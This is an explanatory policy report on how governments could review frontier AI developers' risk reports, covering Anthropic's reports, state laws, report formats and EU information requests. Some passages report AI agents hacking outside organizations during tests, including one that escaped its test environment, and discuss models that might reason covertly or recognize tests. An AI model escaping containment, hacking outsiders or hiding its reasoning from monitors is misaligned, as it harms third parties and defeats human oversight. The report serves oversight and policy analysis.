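# Government review of AI risk reports: report formats, requests for information and the power to block release

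## Risk reports and what it means for a government to review them

In a risk report, a company that builds advanced artificial intelligence describes the dangers its models pose, its safeguards against them, and the danger it believes remains. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, published its first full one in February 2026. Many lawmakers now want developers to send such reports to a government office. Their proposals for what the office should do next range from filing the report to using it as grounds for keeping a model off the market.

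A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. Capability is hard to write into a statute, so legislators usually define the term by the amount of computation used in training. A frontier developer is a company that trains such a model. Many legal texts add a test of company size so that the heaviest duties fall on the richest firms. The Great American AI Act, a federal proposal from June 2026, reserved some duties for developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, as ArcaMax reported. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of mass harm. Several American texts set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident.

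Companies do not always use that last term in the legal sense. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) defines it roughly as existential threats and the destabilization of global systems. It leaves statutory definitions, such as the one in SB 53, California's law on frontier models, to separate compliance documents. A reviewer has to distinguish the two definitions, because an incident that killed 60 people would pass the California threshold but might still fall far below the harms Anthropic has in mind when it rates a risk as "low."

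### How a risk report differs from other safety documents

A safety framework contains a developer's standing rules for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, including the risk from models it has not built yet. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by March 2026. A system card accompanies a single model and describes its tests, abilities and limits.

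A risk report draws on both but goes further than either. It covers all of a developer's significant models at one date, and the developer must state its judgment on how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify that risk.

Incident reports describe something that has already gone wrong, while risk reports assess how likely a worse event is. Each can inform the other. On July 30, 2026, news broke that Anthropic's models had hacked three companies during tests, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas wrote to the company about it, according to the Office of Rep. Casar. Two weeks later, Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents when it raised its rating for one category of risk from "very low" to "low," according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

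### What Anthropic's reports cover

Anthropic would be subject to any law on risk reports, so its rules reflect an interested party's view of what makes a good report. The rules are also unusually detailed, and the company has applied them more than once. It started with a practice run in October 2025, in which Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the models Anthropic had deployed as of that summer. They judged the risk of catastrophe from these models acting against human intentions to be "very low, but not fully negligible."

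Section 3 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026 version) commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. Each report covers every model publicly available on its coverage date, which can be no more than 30 days before publication. It also covers internal models, which customers may never see, if Anthropic has determined that they could pose risks from misalignment (roughly, a model working against what its developers intend) or automated research that significantly exceed those in an earlier report. Any model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research is included automatically. If a much more capable model arrives between reports, the company publishes a separate analysis. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the model Claude Mythos Preview, is a single-model analysis of this kind.

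Anthropic organizes the reports by threat model, meaning a specific account of how an AI system might contribute to a catastrophe. There are four:

- help with making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- help with making new and far more destructive ones
- sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily and trust with sensitive access
- automation of research, above all AI research, at a speed that could upset international security

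For each threat model, the company presents evidence about what its models can do and how they tend to behave, then describes its safeguards, how well they work and the remaining risk. The chapter on new weapons in Anthropic's February 2026 report follows this order, with a look ahead after the risk assessment. The company must also give an overall assessment and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It must review its own conduct too, including internal deployments since the last report and any safeguards that differed from their earlier description.

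When Anthropic judges the industry-wide risk to be high and defends going ahead partly because other companies' models pose similar dangers, it must also compare itself with competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive cannot approve the report without the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company.

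The August 2026 report, 186 pages long, shows what an argument about remaining risk looks like. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), works through its chapter on misalignment claim by claim. Anthropic divides the problem into misalignment it knows about, unknown misalignment that would appear across a broad range of situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts. It then breaks each of these into factors, so that the total is

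$$R = \sum_i p_i \, h_i \, u_i$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that misalignment of kind $i$ occurs, $h_i$ the expected harm if it does, and $u_i$ the fraction of that harm which safeguards fail to prevent. The formula is true by definition. The work lies in arguing that the factors are small, and Anthropic does this mostly in words: harm from known misalignment is low, the broad unknown kind is very unlikely, and so on.

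Much of the case depends on the claim that current models lack strong "covert capabilities," such as the ability to reason toward a harmful act without leaving a trace in their written reasoning. Anthropic concedes in the report that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Mowshowitz thinks the claim is probably true for now but doubts that anyone can measure the quantities in the formula. He also points out that most of the evidence comes from tests, which a model with covert capabilities might recognize as tests. Based on all the claims together, Anthropic rated the risk "very low," then raised the rating to "low" because it had become less certain. An official who accepts the arithmetic could still reject the rating.

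Readers outside the company see an edited text, from which Anthropic may redact material to comply with the law, protect intellectual property or privacy, or keep dangerous information from spreading. In the July 2026 version of its policy, Anthropic promises to disclose that each redaction exists and to try to give a brief reason for it. The April version did not include this promise.

Outside reviewers receive a nearly complete copy of the report. Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days on whether the information is sufficient, how strong the reasoning is, where they disagree, and whether the redactions are reasonable. This review is mandatory in only two cases. The first is when the report covers a model past the policy's threshold for automating AI research and has redactions serious enough to stop a public reader from judging the conclusions. The second is when the Trust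 requests a review, which it has had the power to do since April 2026, according to Anthropic's log of changes (2026). The Trust did not request one for the August report, according to Mowshowitz.

Williams and Freund wrote in March 2026 that no other frontier company gave a structured explanation of its decisions to proceed. They found broadly similar information in two kinds of document that developers prepare for regulators: the quarterly catastrophic risk reports due under SB 53 and the Safety and Security Reports under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. California and EU officials may therefore hold information about other companies that the public has never seen.

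### Why governments want the reports

The developer of a frontier model knows far more about it than anyone outside. Its staff chose and ran the tests, and watched the model at work for weeks or months before release. In September 2026, a coalition of advocacy groups complained in a letter to Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight into what these models can do." Americans for Responsible Innovation, one of the signatories, published the letter (ARI, 2026).

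The groups were arguing for binding standards and had reason to put the point strongly, but the August risk report supports them on at least one matter. In it, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased system, "Model 2," which its staff were using heavily for coding and for generating data. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, so a government that looked at models only when they went on sale would never have examined it. On a test of how far a model could substitute for Anthropic's own researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, against 50.3% for Mythos 5, the company's leading model at the time.

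Developers also gain from releasing their models, which gives them a reason to interpret ambiguous evidence favorably. Williams and Freund write that under Anthropic's older policy, crossing a capability threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. Anthropic gave this as a reason for changing the policy. Any government that attaches consequences to what a developer admits will face the same problem, because heavier consequences give the developer more reason not to be candid. Williams and Freund add that under the newer policy, the company still judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

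Developers do not know some of the things a regulator would like to know. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) highlights a gap in the company's classifiers, the automated filters that screen for dangerous use, that Anthropic did not notice for eleven months. The discovery led the company to retroactively change its rating for known chemical and biological weapons, so an official who had relied on the earlier rating would also have been wrong.

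The hacking incidents followed a similar course. According to a second letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, the earliest occurred in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months, and Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a comparable failure. Anthropic also wrote in August that it had less confidence than before in its assessment of Model 2, because its most concrete tests no longer showed improvements. A report can include only what the company has found, which is one argument for letting outsiders look for themselves. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff of California called the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising suggestions he had heard.

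### Five things a government can do with a report

At a minimum, an agency can receive the report and keep it. It can also do a completeness check, confirming that the report contains everything the rules require without assessing whether the conclusions are right. It can send the developer a clarifying request, which is a question about something in the report or missing from it. It can conduct a merits review, in which officials judge for themselves whether the risk is acceptable. And it can issue an order, for instance that the developer add a safeguard, delay a release or stop using a model internally.

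Each of the five can exist without the next, though people often speak of "review" as if it included them all. An agency with a duty to collect reports may have no staff to read them and no authority to reply. Anthropic's policy provides for checking without judging. About once a year an outside party examines whether the company followed its main procedures, and the policy limits that party to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes." Casar could question the company in his letters and tell it that its answers were troubling, but as a single member of the House he could not make it change anything.

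METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, is the clearest example of a reviewer that can judge a risk report but can't order anything. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied on a survey about use of the model that METR thought provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no." METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because its own evaluations and other later evidence supported that conclusion. An agency that could only grade the report would therefore have failed it, even though an agency asked to judge the risk would have allowed the model's release. METR expected Anthropic to revise the text but could not require it to.

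A government could also issue an order without going through the earlier steps. For example, it could halt a model after an accident or a worrying result from its own tests, even if it has no report on file.

In the April version of its policy, Anthropic wrote that third parties, possibly national regulators, should decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems and whether those arguments are adequate. It did not specify what should happen to a model if its developer's arguments are inadequate, and the American proposals differ most on that point.

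Congress had passed none of those proposals by December 6, 2026. The Great American AI Act appeared as a discussion draft in June. Its core provisions on frontier models became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced on July 23 with five cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). One cosponsor, the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, has since released a revised version, which Obernolte has not formally joined. Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act followed around the start of December. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer wrote the SAFE AI Act draft, having announced an outline on November 19 in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). On December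 4, *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) described the revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act as the three serious frontier AI bills at that point. Only the SAFE AI Act had a Republican backer, Maloy.

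## What a report must contain and the case for a standard format

Three American states have passed laws that make frontier developers report on catastrophic risk, and the European Union has a code of practice that covers similar topics. California acted first, with SB 53 in September 2025. New York enacted its RAISE Act that December, then rewrote it to match California's law, dropping a ban on releasing certain dangerous models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm DWT's note *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois followed on July 6, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026).

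| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who files** | Developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same | Signatories whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk," which EU law presumes above $10^{25}$ operations |
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 | Underlying legal duties since August 2025 |
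| **When** | Model report at or before deployment; internal-use summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer sets | Same, but the state must agree to any other schedule | Same as New York, plus a yearly audit | Model report by the time the model goes on the market, with later updates |
| **With whom** | Model report on the developer's website; internal-use summary to the Office of Emergency Services | Website; new office in the Department of Financial Services | Website; Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security | European AI Office |
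| **Required contents** | Basic facts about the model; large developers add summaries of risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken | Same | Same, with the summaries in machine-readable form | Description of the model and its uses, reasons for judging the risk acceptable, safeguards and security measures |
| **Internal use** | Part of the published framework, plus the confidential summary | Same | Same | No separate summary; the model report describes use in developing or checking other models |

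Large developers in the three states must also publish a safety framework covering ten topics, from capability thresholds to the security of unreleased models.

Under the state laws, developers report through two channels. They publish a transparency report on their website with each new model, and they send the internal-use summary to a state agency in confidence. California already has a web page for submitting the summary, run by Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. Neither document has to match Anthropic's August risk report in length or detail. Under the California text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must give the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. The law sets no length and requires no numbers, so a brief summary of a cursory assessment would seem to comply.

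California's law includes a finding that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting," and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repeats it almost word for word, but neither law sets a standard. California only encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice. A California State Assembly bill analysis lists amendments that simplified the disclosure requirements and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. New York's text is slightly more demanding because the framework must describe "in detail" how a developer handles each topic.

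Illinois added more on checking compliance than on what reports must contain. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, a first for a state AI law according to WSGR Data Advisor. The auditor, who may see unredacted material, reports on whether the company has complied. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three statutes together as a de facto national standard, since developers will operate in all three states. The Illinois act delays the framework and the audit until 2028 but sets no later start date for the transparency report or the internal-use summary. A developer may therefore have to summarize assessments made under its framework a year before Illinois requires it to have a framework.

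The EU document comes closest to a risk report. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) points to its requirement that a signatory give a "detailed justification" for treating its model's systemic risks as acceptable. None of the three states requires that. A developer can satisfy the states' requirements by summarizing what it tested and found, without arguing that the remaining risk is low enough. The EU text is less clear on internal use. It defines "use" to include use by the developer and lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of risk, but Delaney and colleagues say only that the European rules "arguably" cover models that stay inside the company. The AI Office, unlike the state agencies, also has broad powers to demand further information.

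### How thresholds decide who files

The three state laws count a model as a frontier model if training took more than $10^{26}$ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other material changes. A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. It is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large frontier developers must give the states a framework and internal-use summaries. A smaller frontier developer must publish basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, and report serious incidents, but it need not explain how it assessed catastrophic risk.

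The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), also sets its computing threshold at $10^{26}$ operations but measures company size differently. A large frontier developer is one that, over the preceding 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A very large one had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Because a company must meet both tests, a research laboratory that spent several billion dollars and sold nothing would not count as large, however capable its models were.

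A more serious problem is that the computation threshold can miss models that advance the frontier. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Anthropic, December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 used fewer than $10^{26}$ operations. Some of them had advanced the frontier.

A developer whose models all stayed below the threshold would have no duties under the July FRONTIER Act. If Kaplan counts operations as the bill does, Anthropic is probably not in that position, since "most" suggests that at least one of its models used more. It would then be a frontier developer and, given its size, would have to publish a framework. But a developer must publish a transparency report only when it deploys a *frontier model*, and the three-monthly summaries cover the internal use of *frontier models*. Most of Anthropic's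 2026 releases would therefore fall outside both requirements. An accident caused by one of those releases would not count as a critical safety incident, because the bill defines such incidents by reference to frontier models. The same reasoning applies in the three states. California "encouraged, but not required" developers to report incidents involving models below the threshold.

An official may not be able to tell which models are covered. Kaplan said that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have typically been too high, so an outsider relying on them could wrongly think a model is covered. Neither the three state laws nor the July bill requires a transparency report to state training computation, although that number determines whether the developer has to write the report.

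The gap is likely to grow as training becomes more efficient. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of $g$ each year, then a model that once needed $C_0$ operations needs

$$C_t = \frac{C_0}{g^t}$$

after $t$ years. Suppose $g$ is 3, a figure chosen only for illustration. An ability that required $10^{26}$ operations would require about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ two years later and $3.7 \times 10^{24}$ a year after that. Under section 3(f) of the July bill, the responsible official, an Under Secretary of Commerce, could change the threshold by regulation but only upward. The same section directs the Under Secretary to set it where it best captures the models that present catastrophic risk. If those models were getting cheaper to train, the official could not follow the instruction, and Congress would have to amend the law.

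From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can adopt the changes. The department must consider, among other things, whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered.

Anthropic's legislative proposal of June 2026 sets its threshold at $10^{25}$ operations, the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. A model trained with $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations would exceed that threshold but fall below the current American one of $10^{26}$. The lower threshold would cover more models from Anthropic and its competitors, including some that are no longer near the frontier, so it works best alongside a test of company size. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, which helps when a small training run produces a surprisingly capable system.

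### Same headings, same measurements, same standard of argument

Calls for "standardized" reports can mean different things. A regulator could require every developer to cover the same topics under the same headings. It could require them to measure the same things, or at least to describe their measurements in the same way. Or it could hold their arguments to the same standard, so that every claim of low risk needs comparable support. A report can do well on one and badly on another. For example, Anthropic's February chapter on automated research covered the expected topic but did not persuade METR's reviewers.

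Medicine has the best-known example of common headings. A company that wants to sell a new drug in Europe, Japan or the United States submits a Common Technical Document, a format that regulators and the industry agreed on in 2000. It has five modules: regional administrative papers, summaries, manufacturing quality, studies in animals and the laboratory, and clinical studies. Reviewers in Tokyo and Washington can find the same kind of evidence in the same module. The format guideline does not specify which studies a company must run or how good the results must be. Separate guidelines cover how to conduct the studies, and each regulator decides for itself whether to approve the drug.

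STREAM is meant to standardize how developers describe tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues proposed it in 2025, along with a three-page template, after consulting 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A developer following STREAM explains which dangerous ability a test is meant to detect, how the test was built and scored, which version of the model took it, and what the developer did to draw out the model's best performance. The report then gives the results with their uncertainty, compares them with how people did on the test, and explains how they affected the overall conclusion. Two companies can both follow STREAM while using different tests, but their reports should give readers enough information to tell whether the results are comparable.

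In an April 2026 guide for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, Delaney and colleagues proposed a standard internal-use report that developers could use to satisfy SB 53, RAISE and the EU code together. The report should make a "safety case," a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. It addresses two dangers separately: an AI system acting harmfully on its own, and an employee or contractor misusing or stealing a model. For each, the developer considers means, motive and opportunity.

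For an AI system, evidence on means includes its scores on difficult research and programming tests and its ability to reason without leaving a readable trace. Motive covers how it behaves when it appears to be unobserved, and any past misconduct. Opportunity depends on its permissions and on whether monitoring still works under attack. Delaney and colleagues think arguments from a lack of means will weaken soonest, because models keep improving. Arguments from motive will probably matter most in the end, even though motive is the hardest to measure.

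A developer must report only if an internal system poses a higher risk than anything it has released, for instance because the system is more capable or lacks the usual safeguards. If the change has undermined the developer's previous safety case, an update is due within 14 days. Otherwise, a report is due once three months have passed since the last one. A routine report can be short and reuse recent tests.

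The most useful rules in the guide concern reasoning. A developer should present the strongest counterarguments to its own conclusion, state how uncertain it is, and explain why it left out any listed kind of evidence. Without that explanation, an official cannot tell a deliberate omission from an oversight. Full test methods go in a technical annex. Details of protections against insiders go in a separate, confidential annex, because insiders could use them to evade those protections.

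The guide's standard for acceptable risk is more debatable. A developer has to argue that internal use does not add meaningfully to the risk from AI systems and other tools that are already public. This isolates the risk that the internal model adds. But as public models become more dangerous, the baseline rises, so an internal model could pass the test even as the total risk kept growing. An official could adopt the format without adopting this standard.

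### One test result described twice

In a hypothetical case, two developers, A and B, give their models the same public test of expert laboratory knowledge, and both models score 60%.

Two developers' models get equal scores, but the developers describe the results differently. Developer A writes that its model "showed moderate knowledge of laboratory methods and remains well short of a specialist." Developer B writes that its model "answered a majority of expert questions correctly, a result we take seriously." An official with only these sentences could not tell that the scores were equal, and might well think B's model is more dangerous.

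Now suppose that both companies have to fill in fixed fields.

| Field | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 60% | 60% |
| Sample size | 40 questions, drawn at random | 400 questions |
| Effort to draw out the ability | One standard prompt, no tools | Three weeks of adjusting prompts, with search tools |
| Safeguards | On; the model refused 8 questions, counted as wrong | Off |
| 95% uncertainty range | 45% to 75% | 55% to 65% |

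The range comes from the usual approximation for a proportion,

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the score and $n$ the number of questions. With ten times as many questions, B's range is about a third as wide.

The refusals matter more. A's model answered 24 of 40 questions correctly and refused 8. With safeguards off, it might have answered some or all of those 8 correctly, so its score could have been anywhere from 60% to 80%. A also tested it without tools and with only one prompt. B's 60% is probably close to the best its model can do, while A's score could be far below what a determined user would get. An official can now see that A's model may be more dangerous, and that A should repeat the test with safeguards off and more effort.

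The uncertainty range alone would not have revealed this, because it covers only the chance involved in choosing questions. The fields also don't establish whether a score of 60% on this test means real help to someone building a weapon, so the developers still have to argue that point in prose.

### What earlier reporting schemes suggest

The clearest evidence that specific questions produce more information comes from an index of AI companies' disclosures. In 2023, Bommasani and colleagues searched public sources for ten developers and scored each against 100 indicators. The average score was 37. For *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (2024), they asked developers to submit reports on the same 100 indicators, and 14 did. The average rose to 58. Much of the increase came from developers releasing information that had not been public before, on an average of 16.6 indicators each.

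Some of the rise may have other causes, since the second group included different companies, all of which had agreed to take part. The indicators also extend well beyond catastrophic risk to subjects such as copyright and data workers' pay. The companies still withheld a great deal. In both years, most or all disclosed little about the copyright status of their data or the effects of their models after release. Specific questions got companies to release information they were willing to share but had not bothered to publish. The questions were less effective at getting information that companies preferred to keep private.

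The G7's Hiroshima process tried common headings with voluntary participants. In February 2025 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, launched a questionnaire for developers who had agreed to follow the G7's code of conduct, and it published the first 20 or so responses that April. The questions cover seven areas, from how a company identifies risks to how it labels AI-generated content. Readers can compare two companies' answers to the same question, but the answers are mostly prose, so one company may describe a testing program in detail while another only says that it tests. Even with common headings, readers face the same difficulty as with developers A and B.

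The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, legally requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess their risks to society every year, but it does not prescribe a format. In early 2025, a coalition of civil society groups examined the first large batch of reports, published in November 2024, and complained that the platforms wrote much about harmful posts by users and much less about risks from the design of their own services. The groups also found little data to support claims that safeguards worked. They are campaigners with an interest in stricter rules, but readers can check their complaint against the published reports.

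The same law also requires reports on how platforms moderate content, but for these the European Commission adopted common templates in November 2024, with standard categories and counts. The comparison suggests that regulators should first standardize what people already know how to measure. It does not prove that a template would have improved the risk assessments, because removed posts are far easier to count than the effect of a recommendation system on public debate.

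None of these schemes tested whether officials make better decisions when reports share a format. The medicines dossier has the longest record, but drug regulators had decades of experience with clinical trials before they agreed on it. Evaluators of frontier models lack comparable experience with their tests, and some of them doubt that current tests measure the right things.

### Who could set a format

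No American official has an explicit duty to create a template for risk reports. New York's office comes closest, because it may adopt rules "as needed" and consider additional reporting requirements, including having developers send it their frameworks, according to the text from the New York State Senate. DWT notes that California's agency has no comparable general power. If New York issued a detailed template, developers might use it everywhere to avoid writing three versions of a report.

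Section 3(e) of the July bill in the U.S. House of Representatives would let the Under Secretary set "the approaches, formats, and procedures" for the reports that the bill requires. These include the frameworks and transparency reports that companies publish, the internal-use summaries they submit, and the assessments written by licensed independent verification organizations. Issuing these rules is optional, but the bill sets a 180-day deadline for rules on the minimum content of frameworks. An Under Secretary with a small staff would therefore have good reason to leave the formats for later.

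"Formats" clearly covers headings and fixed fields. "Approaches" might also let the official require a particular test, but this is less certain, and a developer facing an expensive test might dispute it. Under that wording, the official does not have to require counterarguments or set a standard of proof.

The bill also requires transparency reports to be machine-readable, in a sentence that closely follows the Illinois law. The drafting seems careless, since the sentence refers to "summaries," a word the federal list of contents does not use. More importantly, a file that software can read may still contain nothing to compare. Developer A's sentence about "moderate knowledge" would be just as vague in a spreadsheet. The requirement becomes useful only once someone specifies which fields the reports must contain.

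The July bill would also require a developer that redacts a published document to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. This would help reviewers more than a common format, which has limited value if the numbers are blacked out. The three state laws require developers to describe their redactions and keep the original for five years, but not to hand it over.

### The case against fixed formats

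Fixed fields can encourage people to fill in boxes instead of thinking. A developer could complete every line correctly without ever asking how its model might cause a disaster, and an official short of time might mistake a complete form for a good one. Companies could also focus on the tests listed on the form and neglect other dangers. Reports in free prose can have the same problems, as the platforms' risk assessments suggest, but a completed form may look more rigorous than a vague essay and so reassure people who should be asking questions. Delaney and colleagues propose a partial remedy, which is to require developers to argue against their own conclusions. Developers could treat this as a formality too, though an expert reader could at least spot a weak counterargument.

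A more serious objection is that the science is too young. Tests quickly become useless as models master them, and Delaney and colleagues already recommend harder ones because the leading models are close to the top of the older scales. A template that required scores on a particular test could soon collect numbers that no longer distinguish one model from another. Even measures that sound simple can lack an agreed definition. The guide recommends measuring the share of a company's own programming tasks that a model can complete, but Delaney and colleagues concede that nobody has settled how to count and weight the tasks, or how much human help would disqualify a result.

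This is a strong argument against making every developer run the same tests, but a much weaker one against making them describe their tests in the same way. Sample size, effort, safeguards and uncertainty will matter even for tests that nobody has invented yet. A developer who thinks a field is meaningless for its model can explain why, and the explanation may be informative. Fixed fields also need not replace the longer argument. The state laws already accept a transparency report that forms part of a larger document such as a system card, so a developer could attach a short table to the document it would have written anyway.

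New dangers are harder to accommodate, because a form reflects what worried its drafters at the time. Anthropic's August 2026 argument about misalignment depended heavily on "covert capabilities," and a template drafted two years earlier might well have had no field for them. An open section for other risks would help, as would a rule that a serious incident triggers a new report, but both depend on developers volunteering the information. Some developers may also object on free-speech grounds, since a detailed form compels them to say more.

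The remaining answer is to revise the form often, and the July bill is poorly designed for that. It requires the Under Secretary to review the rules on frameworks at least once a year but doesn't require this for the rules on formats. All of its regulations would go through federal rulemaking, which usually means publishing a draft and inviting public comment. If the Under Secretary set every field by regulation, adding one for a newly discovered danger could take months, during which developers might release several new models. The Under Secretary could avoid much of that delay by putting only the lasting requirements in the regulation, such as reporting whether safeguards were on, and leaving the list of recommended tests to guidance that staff can update.

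## Requests for clarifying information

A completed form may show that a developer left its safeguards on during a test, but it will seldom show why, or whether the developer also ran the test with them off. To find out, an official has to send a clarifying request. The official might use such a request to ask what a phrase means, what evidence supports a number, or why an expected result is missing. The developer should be able to answer from existing records or what its staff know.

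A demand for a new test goes further than a request for clarification because the developer has to produce evidence that does not exist yet. In an inspection, officials examine systems and records themselves instead of relying on the developer's account. Officials usually open a general investigation to find out whether a company broke the law, and it need not begin with a report. These categories can be hard to tell apart. An official who asks what a model scored with its safeguards off is requesting clarification if the developer ran that test and demanding a new test if it did not, and the official may not know which until the developer answers.

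Officials can ask the same question informally, in a formal request or in a binding order. Representative Casar's letters to Anthropic were informal. A formal request cites a law and sets a deadline. A binding order adds a penalty, usually a fine, for silence or a false answer. Regulators with all three options tend to start informally, because it is quick and a company may speak more freely. However, a company risks little by giving vague answers to an informal request.

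### Articles 91 and 92 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has the most developed procedure so far, described on the European Commission's *Article 91* page. The Commission, acting through its AI Office, may ask the provider of a general-purpose model for the documents that the Act already requires the provider to keep, and for any further information the Commission needs to assess whether the provider is complying. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider. A panel of independent scientists that advises the Commission can also prompt a request by showing that it needs the information for its own work.

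A request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. Lawyers may reply on a company's behalf, but the company remains responsible for errors. The Commission can only ask for what it needs to assess compliance, but most questions about a risk report would qualify because the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks.

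Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance if the answers are insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk at EU level, even if it has not sent an Article 91 request. In both cases, it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission may appoint outside experts and request access to the model, including its source code.

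In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specified that this access may include the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behavior), the computers that host it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would record what the evaluators do. With those logs, a developer could learn the government's tests and train its next model to pass them.

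Article 101 of the Act sets the fines. For a provider with worldwide annual turnover $T$, in millions of euros, the most the Commission can impose is

$$F_{\max} = \max(0.03\,T,\ 15)$$

The €15 million figure sets the maximum fine only for companies with turnover below €500 million. A company with turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The same maximum applies if a company intentionally or negligently ignores an Article 91 request, gives a misleading answer or refuses access under Article 92. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply.

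### What the Commission has asked since August 2026

The AI Office could first use these powers on August 2, 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it had said it preferred to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and use its formal powers if those failed. It sent its first formal requests on August 24. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were more complex than the title suggests. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes the AI Office's approach before August as very cooperative.

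Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked developers how they stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor use after release. Some providers received no request because the Commission had already been talking closely with them, so a formal letter may reflect how cooperative a company has been more than how dangerous its models are.

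The word "simple" may have a legal meaning here. In EU competition law, a company can decline to answer a "simple request," though it can be fined for a misleading answer. A request made by formal decision is binding. Article 91 makes no such distinction and obliges the provider to supply the information. However, Euractiv reports that in practice the Commission would send a second request before fining a company for not answering.

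Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the EU had asked dozens of companies for information after a series of AI incidents. That count is weak evidence about safety, because Euractiv reported that more than 30 companies had received questions about copyright, including some that had not published the required summary of their training data.

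Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on October 14 that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organizations. One OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relied on the Euronews report, both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

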